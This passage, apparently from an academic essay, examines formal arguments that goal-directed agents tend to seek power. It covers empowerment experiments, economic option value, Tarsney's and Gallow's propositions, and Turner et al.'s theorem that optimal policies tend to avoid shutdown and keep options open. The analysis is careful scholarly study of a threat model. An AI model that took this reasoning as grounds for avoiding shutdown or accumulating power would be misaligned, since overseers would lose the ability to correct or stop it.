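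The first test was adapted from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them. A box stood in front of a doorway, and the agent could keep two of the 256 possible four-step sequences. With *m* = 3, about 95 per cent of the selected sequences fell into two nearly equal groups. In one, the agent pushed the box to one side and cleared the door. In the other, it pushed the box into the doorway and blocked its own way through. The program kept this second strategy, which seems perverse, because it had to keep two that contrasted.

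When the researchers gave the agent more foresight by raising *m* to 5, it usually left the box alone, although most people would consider it sensible to clear the door at once. In 92.7 per cent of cases the agent stood just below the box, where it could still push the box either way. From there it could reach 38 states (5.25 bits), compared with 31 states (4.95 bits) after clearing the door at once.

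A harder puzzle had three boxes, each in a separate trap. Of the 268 million possible 14-step sequences, only 13 recovered a box as fully as the puzzle allowed. The agent kept four sequences, and over 100 runs these included a full recovery of the first box 81 per cent of the time, the second 43 per cent and the third 69 per cent. They included solutions for at least two boxes in 58 per cent of runs and for all three in 35 per cent. Together, these figures imply that every run found a solution for at least one box. Four sequences picked at random would include a solution about once in five million attempts. That comparison overstates the method's advantage, though, because the 268 million sequences lead to only 229 different states, which are much easier to choose among.

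The Pac-Man test had no pills or score, only a player in a maze with three ghosts. The ghosts took the shortest path to the player, with a penalty for following one another, so they tended to close in from different sides. The player could predict them fairly well. Anthony and colleagues ran 100 games from each of three starting positions for every combination of *n* and *m*, and counted how many steps the player survived.

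With *m* = 0 the player did not try to escape, and a larger *n* did not help. It counted the states it could reach but ignored what it could do from them, so a cell where a ghost would catch it counted as much as any other. Each step of further forecasting improved survival. A captured player can no longer affect anything, so its empowerment is zero, and the player fled from capture without being told to stay alive. It also let one ghost come right up behind it when the others were far away, because a ghost in that position is completely predictable.

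These results do not carry over to every task. Anthony and colleagues concede that the rules of many games already contain part of the goal, and that Pac-Man is a game of survival. The method would do badly in a maze where the aim was to reach an exit that ended the game, because leaving would reduce the player's empowerment to zero, just as being eaten does. Chess has the same problem. Checkmate ends the game for both players, so counting future options gives no reason to prefer winning to losing.

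These agents also differ from the one in the argument, which has a goal but cannot compute how to reach it. That agent could still calculate its empowerment, since the calculation does not use a goal. But it would have to judge for itself whether its goal was more like surviving in the maze or leaving it.

### The cost of counting options

Empowerment is supposed to help an agent that cannot plan very far, but calculating it also requires planning. With four actions there are 4^*n* sequences of length *n*, as the table shows. With the 30 moves of a typical chess position, there are 30^6, or about 730 million, sequences of six half-moves. Because the number grows this fast, an agent that can't search to the end of a game can't compute its long-range empowerment either.

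One answer is to keep only one sequence for each state reached and extend those sequences one step at a time. In the open room, this would leave 225 sequences after 14 steps instead of 268 million. Anthony and colleagues report that the work then grows with the number of states, which is usually much smaller than the number of sequences. This helps a lot in a grid, where thousands of routes lead to the same cell, but less in chess, where different sequences often lead to different positions and there are some 10^43 positions to reach.

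They also tried a stricter limit, which they called impoverished empowerment. An agent with 4,096 six-step sequences had to choose four to remember. The four usually led in different directions, and very often one of them went through a doorway. But in its basic form this procedure calculates the full empowerment before discarding sequences, so it saves memory more than computation. The computation needed for the two-stage method used in the games still grew exponentially with *m*. The researchers expected the one-sequence-per-state shortcut to reduce it, but had not yet tried this. Three years later, Anthony (2017), in *Self-Motivated Composition of Strategic Action Policies*, still listed achieving similar results with less computation as a goal for further research.

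The agent could settle for a short horizon, as chess programs do, but the right length is hard to choose. If the horizon is too short, the agent cannot tell a dead end from a passage. If it is too long for the size of the world, all positions look equally good because the agent can reach everywhere from everywhere. POWER, a later alternative, avoids part of this difficulty by measuring how well an agent could do from a position across many goals, but it is no easier to compute.

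### What open options cost an agent that has a goal

Keeping options open also slows an agent's progress toward its goal. In *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, Catenacci Volpi and Polani measured this tradeoff by calculating empowerment using only ways of choosing actions that achieve at least a set level of reward on average. A parameter μ controls how much the goal counts. When μ is zero, the agent acts only to keep its options open, and when μ is very large, it takes the best route to its goal.

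In a 9 × 9 grid, the agent lost one point for each step until it reached the goal, and its moves sometimes slipped sideways. When it chose moves only for the options they left open, its average two-step empowerment was 1.93 bits and its regret, the reward lost compared with the best possible play, was 1.78 points. An agent that chose its next two moves this way and then played perfectly would therefore arrive nearly two steps late on average. As μ rose, regret and empowerment both fell towards zero.

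The two-step delay recurs each time the agent chooses options over progress. In another grid, the shortest route to the goal led through a narrow tunnel with little room for manoeuvre, and every other route was much longer. The agent had the location of the goal and a route to it. With μ = 0.03 it stopped at the mouth of the tunnel, and with μ = 0.04 it stopped one cell inside, so it never reached the goal at either setting. It went through only at a higher setting, 0.17.

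The trade-off is sometimes milder. In the 9 × 9 grid, an agent with μ = 0.25 always reached the goal and passed through open areas on the way when it could. In a third maze with two possible goals, the agent went up a central route that served both and committed to one only when it had to.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest that having spare options helps when the goal may change. They tested this in a maze where the goal jumped to a random place after five to eight steps. One agent had been taking the shortest route, through a tunnel, and the other a longer, more open one. Over 10,000 simulations, the second agent did no worse after the change and perhaps slightly better. This is weak support, particularly because the comparison began only when the goal moved and so left out any time the second agent had already lost by taking the longer route. The two researchers also mention a related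 use, in which a computer-controlled companion in a video game acts to increase the human player's empowerment instead of its own.

### How the strongest engines judge a position

For decades programmers refined Shannon's recipe for chess programs by adding terms for king safety, pawn structure and many other features, and by tuning the weights through test games. Stockfish, a free program written by volunteers, had one of the best such formulas, which included bonuses for mobility. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* describes the alternative that its developers added in August 2020, a small neural network fast enough to run on ordinary processors. The network learned to score positions from millions of examples that the engine had already evaluated by searching.

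The handwritten formula stayed in the program for several more releases, although it did less and less. According to the developers' note on its removal, reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, the formula made up roughly a quarter of Stockfish's code and added about two points to the program's strength on the Elo rating scale. That changes the expected score in a game by about 0.3 of a percentage point. By Stockfish 16.1, evaluation relied entirely on neural networks, according to the release notes.

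The later code no longer has a handwritten mobility term, but material counts lasted a little longer. Stockfish's 2025 source code still used a plain count of the pieces to decide when a smaller, faster network was good enough, and it adjusted the final score according to both sides' total remaining material. The developers have since retired the smaller network, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0944* (2026) records that they then deleted the function that compared the two sides' material.

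People still choose what information the network receives. Stockfish 18, released in January 2026, added inputs for which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19, released later that year, added inputs for pairs of pawns. The network may well have learned something like mobility from these inputs, but no programmer sets a weight for it. Stockfish remains the strongest engine. Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal* reports that it has won the Top Chess Engine Championship twelve seasons in a row.

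Stockfish still cannot search chess to the end. On the fastest hardware it can search more than 500 million positions a second, and at that speed Shannon's estimated 10^120 possible games would take about 6 × 10^103 years. The program still relies on a stand-in for winning, though a much better one than counting pieces and moves. General-purpose measures such as material and mobility were useful until a good way to estimate the chance of winning directly replaced them.

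That improvement depended on training the network for Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, another leading engine. Few goals outside games come with comparable data. An agent that wants the first proof of a particular theorem, or wants a particular child to be thriving at forty, has no finished attempts at that goal to learn from. It may be able to learn from similar cases, but if there are none, it has only measures about as crude as Shannon's.

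## Choosing a set of options before knowing which one is wanted

Counting a chess player's legal moves treats every move as equally useful. Economists have a more exact way to value a set of options for people who do not yet know which one they will want. In the standard example, someone chooses a menu today and will order one dish from it tomorrow.

Someone who already knows they prefer steak to fish values a menu with both exactly as much as a menu with steak alone. For anyone with a settled taste, two menus combined are only as good as the better of the two. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who don't follow this rule. They rate a menu at least as highly as any part of it, and they may prefer the combined menu to either menu alone.

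Kreps proved that a simple formula describes such people if they meet one more condition. When adding salad to a menu makes no difference to them, it must still make no difference after the menu has grown in other ways. They then rank menus as if they were calculating

V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s)

Here A is the menu, s is a taste the person might have tomorrow, and U(x, s) is how much dish x is worth to someone with that taste. To score the menu, the person finds the value of its best dish under each possible taste and adds these values up. Suppose there are two possible tastes, one that values fish at 1 and steak at 0, and another that does the reverse. A menu with only one of the dishes scores 1, and a menu with both scores 2.

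Anyone who uses the formula meets the condition about salad. Adding a dish never lowers the best value for any taste, so if adding salad leaves the total unchanged, salad was not strictly the best dish for any taste. Adding other dishes to the menu cannot change that. Deriving a set of tastes from a person's rankings is harder.

The words "as if" matter because many different sets of tastes can fit the same rankings. In the example, each taste could value its less favoured dish at 0.99 instead of 0. Either dish alone would then score 1.99 and both together 2, so the person would rank the menus in the same order but hardly care about having a choice. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) obtained a unique set of tastes by enlarging the set of things a person could choose between. It also allowed for people who sometimes prefer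 a shorter menu, such as a dieter who would rather not see the cake.

Kreps later reinterpreted the model as one of unforeseen contingencies. On that reading, people may want a longer menu because they suspect that something will come up, even if they cannot list the moods they might be in. An agent that cannot work out where its options lead might value them for the same vague reason. Whether it would be right to do so depends on what happens between today and tomorrow.

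### What waiting is worth

Economists usually study this through irreversible decisions. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that in some important cases, uncertainty about a project's environmental costs itself lowers the project's net benefit, so an efficient policy would generally restrict the project. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, reduced the model to two periods and a tract of land that, once developed, stays developed.

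In an invented example, leaving the land wild is worth 0 in each period, and developing it now brings in 2 in the first period. In the second period, developed land is equally likely to be worth 10 or −6, so it is worth 2 on average.

A planner who expects to learn nothing more develops now, because that is worth 2 + 2 = 4, while waiting and developing later is worth only 2. But if the planner will learn the second-period value just before that period starts, it is better to wait. The planner can then develop if the value is 10, which happens half the time, and otherwise leave the land alone, for an average of 5 instead of the 4 from developing now.

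The option value is the difference that learning makes to someone who waits:

option value = E[max] − max E

E[max] is the average result of choosing after learning, and max E is the best average result from choosing beforehand. In the example, the difference between them is 5 − 2 = 3. Fisher shows that this difference is never negative, because someone who learns something can always ignore it and choose as they would have anyway. The result does not depend on any dislike of risk.

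Waiting can be the worse choice even when the option value is positive. If developing now brought in 4 in the first period instead of 2, the option value would still be 3, but developing now would be worth 6 and waiting would be worth 5.

Fisher took the option value to be equivalent to the value, in investment theory, of being able to postpone an investment. A later paper, *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent*, found mistakes in the proof and split the investment version into the value of new information and the value of postponement itself. With the original numbers, these are 3 and −2, since a planner who learns nothing would lose 2 by waiting. Their sum, 1, is what the better-informed planner gains by waiting instead of developing. *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) similarly distinguishes Arrow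 and Fisher's quantity, which measures the value of learning for someone who has already decided to preserve, from the investment version, which measures the net value of preserving. An agent deciding whether to keep its options open needs the net value.

According to the OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis, this adjustment is needed when uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more are all present. The guidance gives fishing fleets as a common example of an irreversible investment, because the boats have only one use. Acquiring resources therefore does not always keep an agent's options open. Someone who spends their savings on trawlers has acquired a resource but given up most of what the money could have bought.

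### Three diners

To compare different kinds of ignorance, suppose that each dish on a menu has a value between 0 and 1 to the diner, with every value equally likely and the dishes independent. A single dish is worth 1/2 on average. The best of n dishes is worth less than x only if all n of them are, which has probability xⁿ. The average value of the best dish is therefore

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1).

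| Dishes on the menu | Average value of the best | Added by the last dish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | – |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.083 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.033 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.0001 |

Any dish is worth 1/2 to a diner on average, and the better of two dishes is worth 2/3. A diner who will know their taste by the time they order therefore gains 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6 from having a second dish on the menu. This gain is the option value, E[max] − max E. It falls to zero if the diner will never know their taste, because they have to order blindly and get 1/2 on average with either menu.

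A third diner has to think to find out which dish they would prefer, and thinking lowers their payoff by c. If c is less than 1/6, this diner gains 1/6 − c from the second dish. If c is higher, the diner does better not to think, and the second dish is worth nothing.

An agent with an intractable goal is most like the diner who has to think. It knows what it wants, and the value of each option is already fixed, but it can learn that value only by working it out, not by waiting. The gain is even smaller if the thinking might fail. If it succeeds with probability p, the second dish is worth p/6 − c, where c is the effort of thinking. When c is 0.05, the diner should think only if p is above 30 per cent. For an agent that wants the hash of the universe to be zero, p is effectively zero.

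If thinking takes as much effort today as tomorrow, the diner can think today and order the better dish immediately. The result is 2/3 − c either way, so keeping both dishes available gains the diner nothing. An agent has a reason to keep options open if it expects that choosing between them will take less effort later.

Gathering resources could make thinking worthwhile. Suppose that thinking lowers the diner's payoff by 0.2 today, which is more than the 1/6 gained by choosing the better of two dishes, and that a faster computer would reduce the loss to 0.05. The computer and the second dish are useful only together, because the second dish gives the diner a choice to calculate and the computer makes the calculation worth doing. Together they are worth 1/6 − 0.05, or about 0.117, before subtracting the price of the computer. This is the best case for acquiring both options and resources.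 If the two together cost more than 0.117, the diner should just order something.

A diner could also evaluate just one of the two dishes, order it if it is worth more than 1/2, and otherwise order the other one unexamined. On average this gives 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/8. Evaluating one dish takes half as much thinking as evaluating both, and achieves three-quarters of the gain (1/8 instead of 1/6).

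The effort of evaluating options limits how many are worth having. Suppose each dish the diner evaluates lowers their payoff by 0.02. If the best dish so far is worth z, evaluating another improves on it by (1 − z)²/2 on average, which is more than 0.02 only while z is below 0.8. The diner should therefore stop at the first dish worth at least 0.8, which takes five evaluations on average if the menu is long enough. A menu of 20 dishes contains such a dish about 99 per cent of the time, so a menu of 1,000 is hardly any better. If each evaluation lowered the payoff by a hundredth as much, the diner would wait for a dish worth at least 0.98 and evaluate about 50 dishes. An agent that can evaluate options with less effort therefore has more use for a long menu.

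All of these figures assume that the dishes are independent. Two dishes that always had the same value would be no better than one. If their values always added up to 1, so that one was as good as the other was bad, the second dish would add 1/4 for a diner who will know their taste. The benefit of having more options depends on how differently they might turn out, which counting them doesn't measure.

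### Predicting a choice without knowing the goal

An observer who does not know a diner's taste can use similar arithmetic to predict which menu the diner will choose. Suppose one menu has only fish, another has fish and steak, and half of all diners prefer steak. Those diners will choose the longer menu. The other half prefer fish, so they do not mind which menu they get. If those who prefer fish toss a coin, diners overall will choose the longer menu three-quarters of the time.

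Tarsney generalises this to decision trees, which set out an agent's successive choices, the chance events between them and the final outcomes. A strategy fixes what the agent would do at every choice, so it gives each outcome a probability. Tarsney calls this assignment of probabilities a lottery. Each position in the tree makes a certain set of lotteries available. An earlier theorem compares positions in a related way for Markov decision processes, which model an environment as states, actions and the chances of moving between states. That theorem assumes that agents add up rewards over time, whereas Tarsney allows any scoring of the final outcomes.

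Tarsney again draws the agent's scores at random, with no outcome favoured in advance. The draw could land in any region of possible scores, however small, and it almost never produces an agent indifferent between all outcomes.

In the simplest comparison, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. Tarsney's Proposition 1 is that a randomly drawn agent is then more likely than not to choose the position with more power. In outline, the proof runs as follows:

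1. Every lottery in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so the agent can always do at least as well with the larger set. It never strictly prefers the smaller one.
2. Take a lottery that only the larger set offers. Because agents can randomise between strategies, the smaller set has no gaps or dents, and a flat surface can separate it from the extra lottery. That surface corresponds to a way of scoring the outcomes on which the extra lottery beats everything in the smaller set.
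3. If it wins by a margin δ, it still wins after every outcome's score changes by less than δ/2. A whole region of scorings therefore favours the larger set, and the random draw has some chance of landing there.
4. In all other cases the agent is indifferent and picks at random. The larger set therefore wins more than half the time.

The proof shows that the figure is more than half, but not how much more. It was three-quarters for the two menus, but it could be barely more than half if the extra lottery differs only slightly from the others or appeals to very few agents.

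Proposition 2 gives a stronger result for a stronger kind of power, where the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. This means that from any lottery in the smaller set, the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. Every agent that is not indifferent between all outcomes strictly prefers the larger set, because it can shift some probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. A randomly drawn agent chooses the larger set with probability 1.

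Such an agent will also take some risk to reach a position with more options. Suppose it scores three outcomes at 1, 0.5 and 0. In one position, each outcome has a 1/3 chance, so the agent's average score is 0.5. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 0.4 and leave the others at 0.3. Raising the chance of the best outcome gives an average of 0.55. The agent would therefore try to move to the second position if the risk of getting the worst outcome instead were below 1 in 11.

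These two results cover several of the aims that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. A destroyed agent can no longer affect anything, so it has only one lottery available. If a surviving agent could get that same lottery by doing nothing, survival gives it at least the same options. Free information cannot shrink the set of available lotteries either, because the agent can act as though it had never learned it. Tarsney regards the case for money, energy and computing as more tenuous, because the claim that they help with every possible end is quite idealised.

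### When no ranking works

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so neither option's set of lotteries contains the other's. Tarsney therefore tries a looser comparison that allows outcomes to be relabelled. A position with a menu of steak and salad counts as more powerful than one with only fish, because swapping the names "fish" and "steak" would make the first menu include the second. A random agent is always at least as likely to choose the more powerful position as the other, but the two may be equally likely. Only a stricter version, in which the relabelled smaller set lies wholly inside the larger one, guarantees that the agent is more likely to choose the more powerful position.

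Proposition 5 shows that this approach cannot rank every pair of positions. For example, it cannot rank the following two positions, which share the same four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can remove any one outcome, leaving the other three with a chance of 1/3 each. In the second, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the other three with 1/6 each.

| | Remove one outcome | Boost one outcome |
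|---|---|---|
| Easily satisfied agent: three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Demanding agent: one outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The easily satisfied agent wants to remove the one bad outcome, and the demanding agent wants to boost the one good outcome. Suppose two observers have no idea which outcomes agents like. One thinks nearly all agents are easily satisfied and expects nearly all of them to choose removal, while the other thinks nearly all are demanding and expects nearly all of them to choose the boost. Both observers meet all of Tarsney's assumptions, so no ranking that compares these two options can be right for both.

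For any four scores, the agent prefers removal if the middle two add up to more than the best and worst combined. If the scores are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, as with the dishes, this happens exactly half the time. The two positions also tie on one natural measure of power, which is the highest chance the agent can give to a group of outcomes, averaged over every possible group. Both score about 0.65, although each would be almost everyone's choice in one of the two populations.

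An agent that cannot calculate with its goal may still know what kind of goal it has. Someone who wants a proof of a particular theorem resembles the demanding agent, because anything short of a proof counts as failure. That person should value the ability to make one outcome much more likely. Parents who think most schools would suit their child well enough have more reason to want the ability to avoid the bad ones. So an agent with even a rough idea of whether good outcomes are rare or common can work out which kind of power to seek.

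### Is it trivial that power is useful?

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness true by definition. If power means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without sacrificing anything, then it is useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody concludes from this that intelligent machines will seek candles. If power means having more options, Gallow doubts that it is always useful, because more options take longer to consider and having them may make other people resentful.

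Gallow also objects to the inference that an agent will pursue something because it would be useful, which is the weak point in the argument for gathering resources first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many things, but Gallow is not trying to become one because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

Tarsney replies that the first two propositions are elementary but still informative. They apply to power over outcomes in general, defined without reference to what the agent wants, so they are not true by definition in the way Gallow describes. They also bear on what agents will do, because an agent that strictly prefers a more powerful position will make some sacrifice or take some risk to reach it. This only partly answers the billionaire objection, because the propositions don't establish how large a sacrifice or risk the preference justifies, and reaching the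 position may require a much larger one.

A longer menu is less useful to an agent that cannot easily compute. In Tarsney's trees, the agent finds the best strategy without effort, so extra lotteries can never hurt. For the diner who loses 0.02 for each dish evaluated, options beyond the first 20 or so are nearly worthless, and if keeping them uses any resources, the diner is better off without them.

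Gallow also finds that random desires are equally likely to favour either action in a single choice between two, but that three biases appear when there are more actions or a series of choices.

One bias is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose an agent chooses between one action with a certain outcome and two others, each of which is a coin toss between two further outcomes. If the agent's desires for the five outcomes are independent draws from the same bell curve, it picks the certain outcome about 37 per cent of the time and each coin toss about 32 per cent. The value of a coin toss is the average of two random values, which tends to be closer to the middle than a single value, so a coin toss is less often the best choice and less often the worst. Gallow sees no reason why this should favour resources or better thinking. An agent that improves its own thinking may leave more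 to chance, because it does not know what it will decide afterwards.

Gallow also finds that agents often have reason to keep their present desires, because an agent with new desires might choose something that ranks low by its present ones.

The most relevant bias here is towards choices that lead to more choices. Suppose an agent is offered ten different prizes, one a day, and can either take the day's prize and stop or wait for the next. If its desires are random, the first prize is its favourite only one time in ten, so it waits the other nine times. But Gallow warns that this is not a bias towards staying alive. If an agent can either stop safely or play Russian roulette, and faces the same choice each time it survives, playing leads to more possible choices. An agent with random desires is therefore more likely to play than to stop, all else being equal.

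Part of the disagreement comes from how the two philosophers describe outcomes. Gallow lets agents care about how they reach an outcome as well as what it is, so fish ordered from a short menu and fish ordered from a long one are different outcomes. No two menus then share an outcome, so Proposition 1 never applies. With independent random values, the menu of fish and steak beats the menu of fish alone two-thirds of the time instead of three-quarters. Tarsney accepts that such preferences would rule out the certainty in Proposition 2, because an agent might dislike seeking power. But an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect a dislike of power than a liking for it, so Tarsney thinks a tendency towards power would probably remain. In the menu example, a weaker tendency does remain.

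### Why near-absolute power is different

If an agent can bring about any outcome with certainty, it can obtain every possible lottery over outcomes by randomising. Its set of obtainable lotteries therefore contains every other set, and there is no trade-off between kinds of power. The easily satisfied agent can avoid its one bad outcome and the demanding agent can get its one good outcome, so neither could do better with a different set.

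Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive as absolute power. Suppose an agent could give any one of the same four outcomes a 97 per cent chance, leaving 1 per cent for each of the others. The demanding agent would get 0.97, far more than the 1/2 from boosting. The easily satisfied agent would get 0.99, slightly less than the 1 from removing the bad outcome, so it would still turn the offer down. Tarsney makes the same exception for agents whose prospects are already very good, and another for cases where seeking power requires large sacrifices. Tarsney thinks the results may predict relatively little in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and pursuing it means giving up a quiet life.

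Tarsney's comparisons predict even less about an agent that cannot find its best strategy, because they count every strategy open to the agent, including those it could never work out. By this measure, if the Riemann hypothesis has a proof short enough to type, Minsky's machine had all the power it needed on its first day, and more computers would have added nothing.

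## The theorem that optimal policies tend to seek power

Tarsney's propositions resemble an earlier theorem from *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021). The theorem is about Markov decision processes, in which a reward function gives each state a number and the agent tries to maximize its total reward over time. A policy is optimal if no other policy achieves a larger total. The theorem describes what optimal policies for different reward functions have in common.

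### A junction and two rooms

The paper's main example is small enough to work through by hand. An agent stands at a junction with three exits. One leads to a shutdown state that it can never leave. The other two each lead through a doorway into a room, which the agent also can't leave. Each room has a lower place and an upper place. In the right-hand room, the agent can stay in either place indefinitely. In the left-hand room, it can stay in the lower place, but it must return there immediately after going to the upper one. The example has eight states: the junction, shutdown, two doorways and four places.

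Turner and colleagues first leave the rewards out and ask only which states the agent can visit, and how often. They discount later visits, so a visit *t* steps from now counts for γ^*t*, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. A patient agent has a γ close to 1. With γ = 1/2, an agent that stays in one state for ever makes 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 discounted visits to it. If the agent always does the same thing in the same place, these are all the patterns open to it:

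| Starting state | Discounted visits to each place |
|---|---|
| Shutdown | 2 to shutdown |
| Lower place, left room | 2 lower; or 4/3 lower and 2/3 upper |
| Lower place, right room | 2 lower; or 4/3 lower and 2/3 upper; or 1 lower and 1 upper |

In each room, going up and down forever produces the second pattern, and going up and staying there produces the third. For any reward function, the value of a pattern is the number of visits to each place multiplied by that place's reward, added up over all the places.

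POWER, in capitals, is the paper's measure of how well an agent can do from a state on average across many reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that the agent can collect from state s if its reward function is R, and E averages over a distribution of reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and its choices can't affect that reward. The later steps have a combined weight of γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front converts the total into an average reward per step. POWER discounts later rewards, so it doesn't need the fixed horizon that empowerment does.

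Suppose every state's reward is an independent draw from between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. An agent in the shutdown state gets that state's reward forever, so its POWER is 1/2. In the right-hand room, POWER is 2/3, because the agent can settle in the better of the two places and the better of two draws averages 2/3. In the left-hand room, if the upper place is better than the lower by d, alternating between the two places gains d/(1 + γ) per step over staying in the lower one. Counting cases where the upper place is worse as zero, d averages 1/6. POWER in the lower place is therefore 1/2 + 1/(6(1 + γ)), which is about 0.61 when γ is 1/2 and 0.58 when γ is close to 1.

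These calculations are the same as those for the diner who will know their taste by the time they order. A state corresponds to a menu, and its POWER corresponds to the value of the best dish on that menu, averaged across the diner's possible tastes.

### Swapping the labels

The figures above assume that each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, but real goals don't assign rewards this way. An early version of the theorem needed this assumption, but the published version avoids it by comparing each reward function with copies in which the same rewards are assigned to different states.

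Imagine swapping the rewards of the two lower places, of the two upper places and of the two doorways. The right-hand room allows every pattern that the left-hand room allows, plus one more, so the proof can go as follows:

1. Take any reward function R that makes the left-hand room strictly better than the right. Let R′ be the same function after the swap.
2. Under R′, an agent in the right-hand room can copy whatever it would have done on the left under R, and collect the same reward. So the right-hand room is worth at least as much under R′ as the left was under R.
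3. Under R′, an agent in the left-hand room can copy only some of what it could have done on the right under R. So the left-hand room is worth no more under R′ than the right was under R.
4. Putting these together, R′ makes the right-hand room strictly better.
5. Swapping a second time restores R, so no two reward functions share a partner. For every one that favours the left, there is a different one that favours the right.

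Sometimes going right is optimal for both partners. Suppose the upper place on the left has a reward of 1, the upper place on the right has 0.6 and everything else has 0. A patient agent can average only 1/2 on the left, because it has to keep coming back down, so it goes right, where it can average 0.6. After the swap it still goes right, where it can now average 1.

Turner and colleagues say that "most" reward functions favour an action if, among the relabelled versions of any reward function, at least as many make that action optimal as make the alternative optimal. The counts can tie, as they do when a single state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0. Of the eight relabelled versions, three send the agent left, three send it right, one sends it to shutdown, and the last rewards only the junction, which the agent is about to leave for good. If the rewards are independent and uniform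 and the agent is very patient, the right-hand room is best about 47 per cent of the time, the left-hand room 29 per cent and shutdown 24 per cent.

The same pairing argument shows that the right-hand room has at least as much POWER as the left for most distributions of reward functions. But the action that leads to more POWER is not always optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues give an environment where one move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and another to 2/3, but when rewards are drawn uniformly, the first move is optimal only a third of the time and is a detour otherwise.

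The swap also requires the choice of room to be final. If the agent could walk back to the junction, a wrong turn would reduce its reward very little, and this version of the theorem would not apply to its first move. "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" suggests that forks meeting the theorem's conditions are reasonably common wherever actions are irreversible.

### Shutdown against nine other endings

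Later choices matter more to a patient agent. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's online explanation of the theorem, describes a game in which the agent can eat candy now, or wait and then either eat chocolate or hug a friend. If the rewards are drawn independently, an agent that cares only about the next step waits half the time, while a very patient one waits two-thirds of the time because two of the three outcomes require waiting.

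The main theorem concerns a perfectly patient agent, which cares only about its average reward in the long run. That average depends on the agent's long-run pattern, meaning the share of time it eventually spends in each state. Suppose there are two sets of these patterns, that relabelling states turns the smaller set into part of the larger, and that no other pattern worth choosing shares a state with either. Then, for any reward function, at least as many of its relabelled versions make it optimal to end up in the larger set as in the smaller.

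A patient agent therefore tends not to stay forever in any one particular state if there are others where it could stay. Turner and colleagues apply this to shutdown, which models often represent as a single state that the agent cannot leave.

Suppose one branch leads to shutdown and another lets the agent choose among nine other end states. If the ten rewards are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the second branch is best 90 per cent of the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. In this example, we can get the same proportion without assuming independence by counting the ways to assign rewards to end states. Any ten different rewards can be assigned to the ten end states in 3,628,800 ways, and exactly a tenth of these give shutdown the highest reward.

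With 999 other end states, the figure would be 99.9 per cent. Turner applies the same reasoning to a position in noughts and crosses where five moves end the game at once and a sixth leaves five possible final boards. A patient agent with random rewards plays the sixth move half the time and each of the others a tenth of the time. In Pac-Man, being caught leads to one "game over" screen, while a player who stays alive can reach thousands of other long-run patterns.

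The theorem describes where agents end up and implies little about the route they take. A robot with random rewards will probably not stay forever in the exact centre of a room, but it may well cross the centre on its way somewhere else.

The theorem also doesn't directly cover resources. In a comment on the online explanation, John Wentworth pointed out that these models treat the whole world as one undivided state, so they can't separately represent money or energy that an agent might have more of, or a rival who wants the same supply. He suggested starting instead from the fact that few things matter over a long period. In a real-time strategy game, units and buildings come and go, and almost all that matters in the long run is a few resource counts, so any player who wants to control something far off must compete for those resources. Turner agreed with the criticism. Benson-Tilsen and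 Soares had included resources in their model from the start, but in the 2021 paper the step from keeping options open to accumulating resources is a conjecture.

### An agent that learns its goal on arrival

The average in POWER can represent either an observer's uncertainty about what an agent wants or the agent's own uncertainty about it. If the agent will learn its reward function when it reaches a state and then follow an optimal policy, the state's POWER is the agent's expected reward per step from then on.

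Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, turned this second reading into a theorem. An assistant acts for a while without knowing its reward function, and then a person reveals it. They compare this with a taxi driver who has no passenger yet and heads for a place from which many likely trips are short. If the person reveals the function after step *t*, the assistant's expected reward, scaled to a single step, is

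(1 − γ) × (R̄(s₀) + γR̄(s₁) + … + γ^*t* R̄(s_*t*)) + γ^(*t*+1) × POWER(s_*t*, γ)

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the states it passes through and R̄ is the average of the reward functions it might have. The first part is what it can expect to collect while it is still ignorant. The second is what its position will be worth once it knows. With γ = 0.9, POWER has a weight of about 31 per cent if the person speaks up after ten steps, and less than half a per cent after fifty. An assistant that expects to wait that long does better to collect whatever is good on average. If every state looks equally good on average, though, the first part is the same whatever it does, and its best policy is to seek POWER alone.

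An agent that knows its goal but may fail to compute how to reach it benefits less from having more options. On the branch with nine end states, it would get 0.9 on average if it finished computing in time and 0.5 if it had to pick blindly. If it finishes with probability p, the branch is worth 0.5 + 0.4p, compared with 0.5 for shutdown, so the advantage shrinks as p falls.

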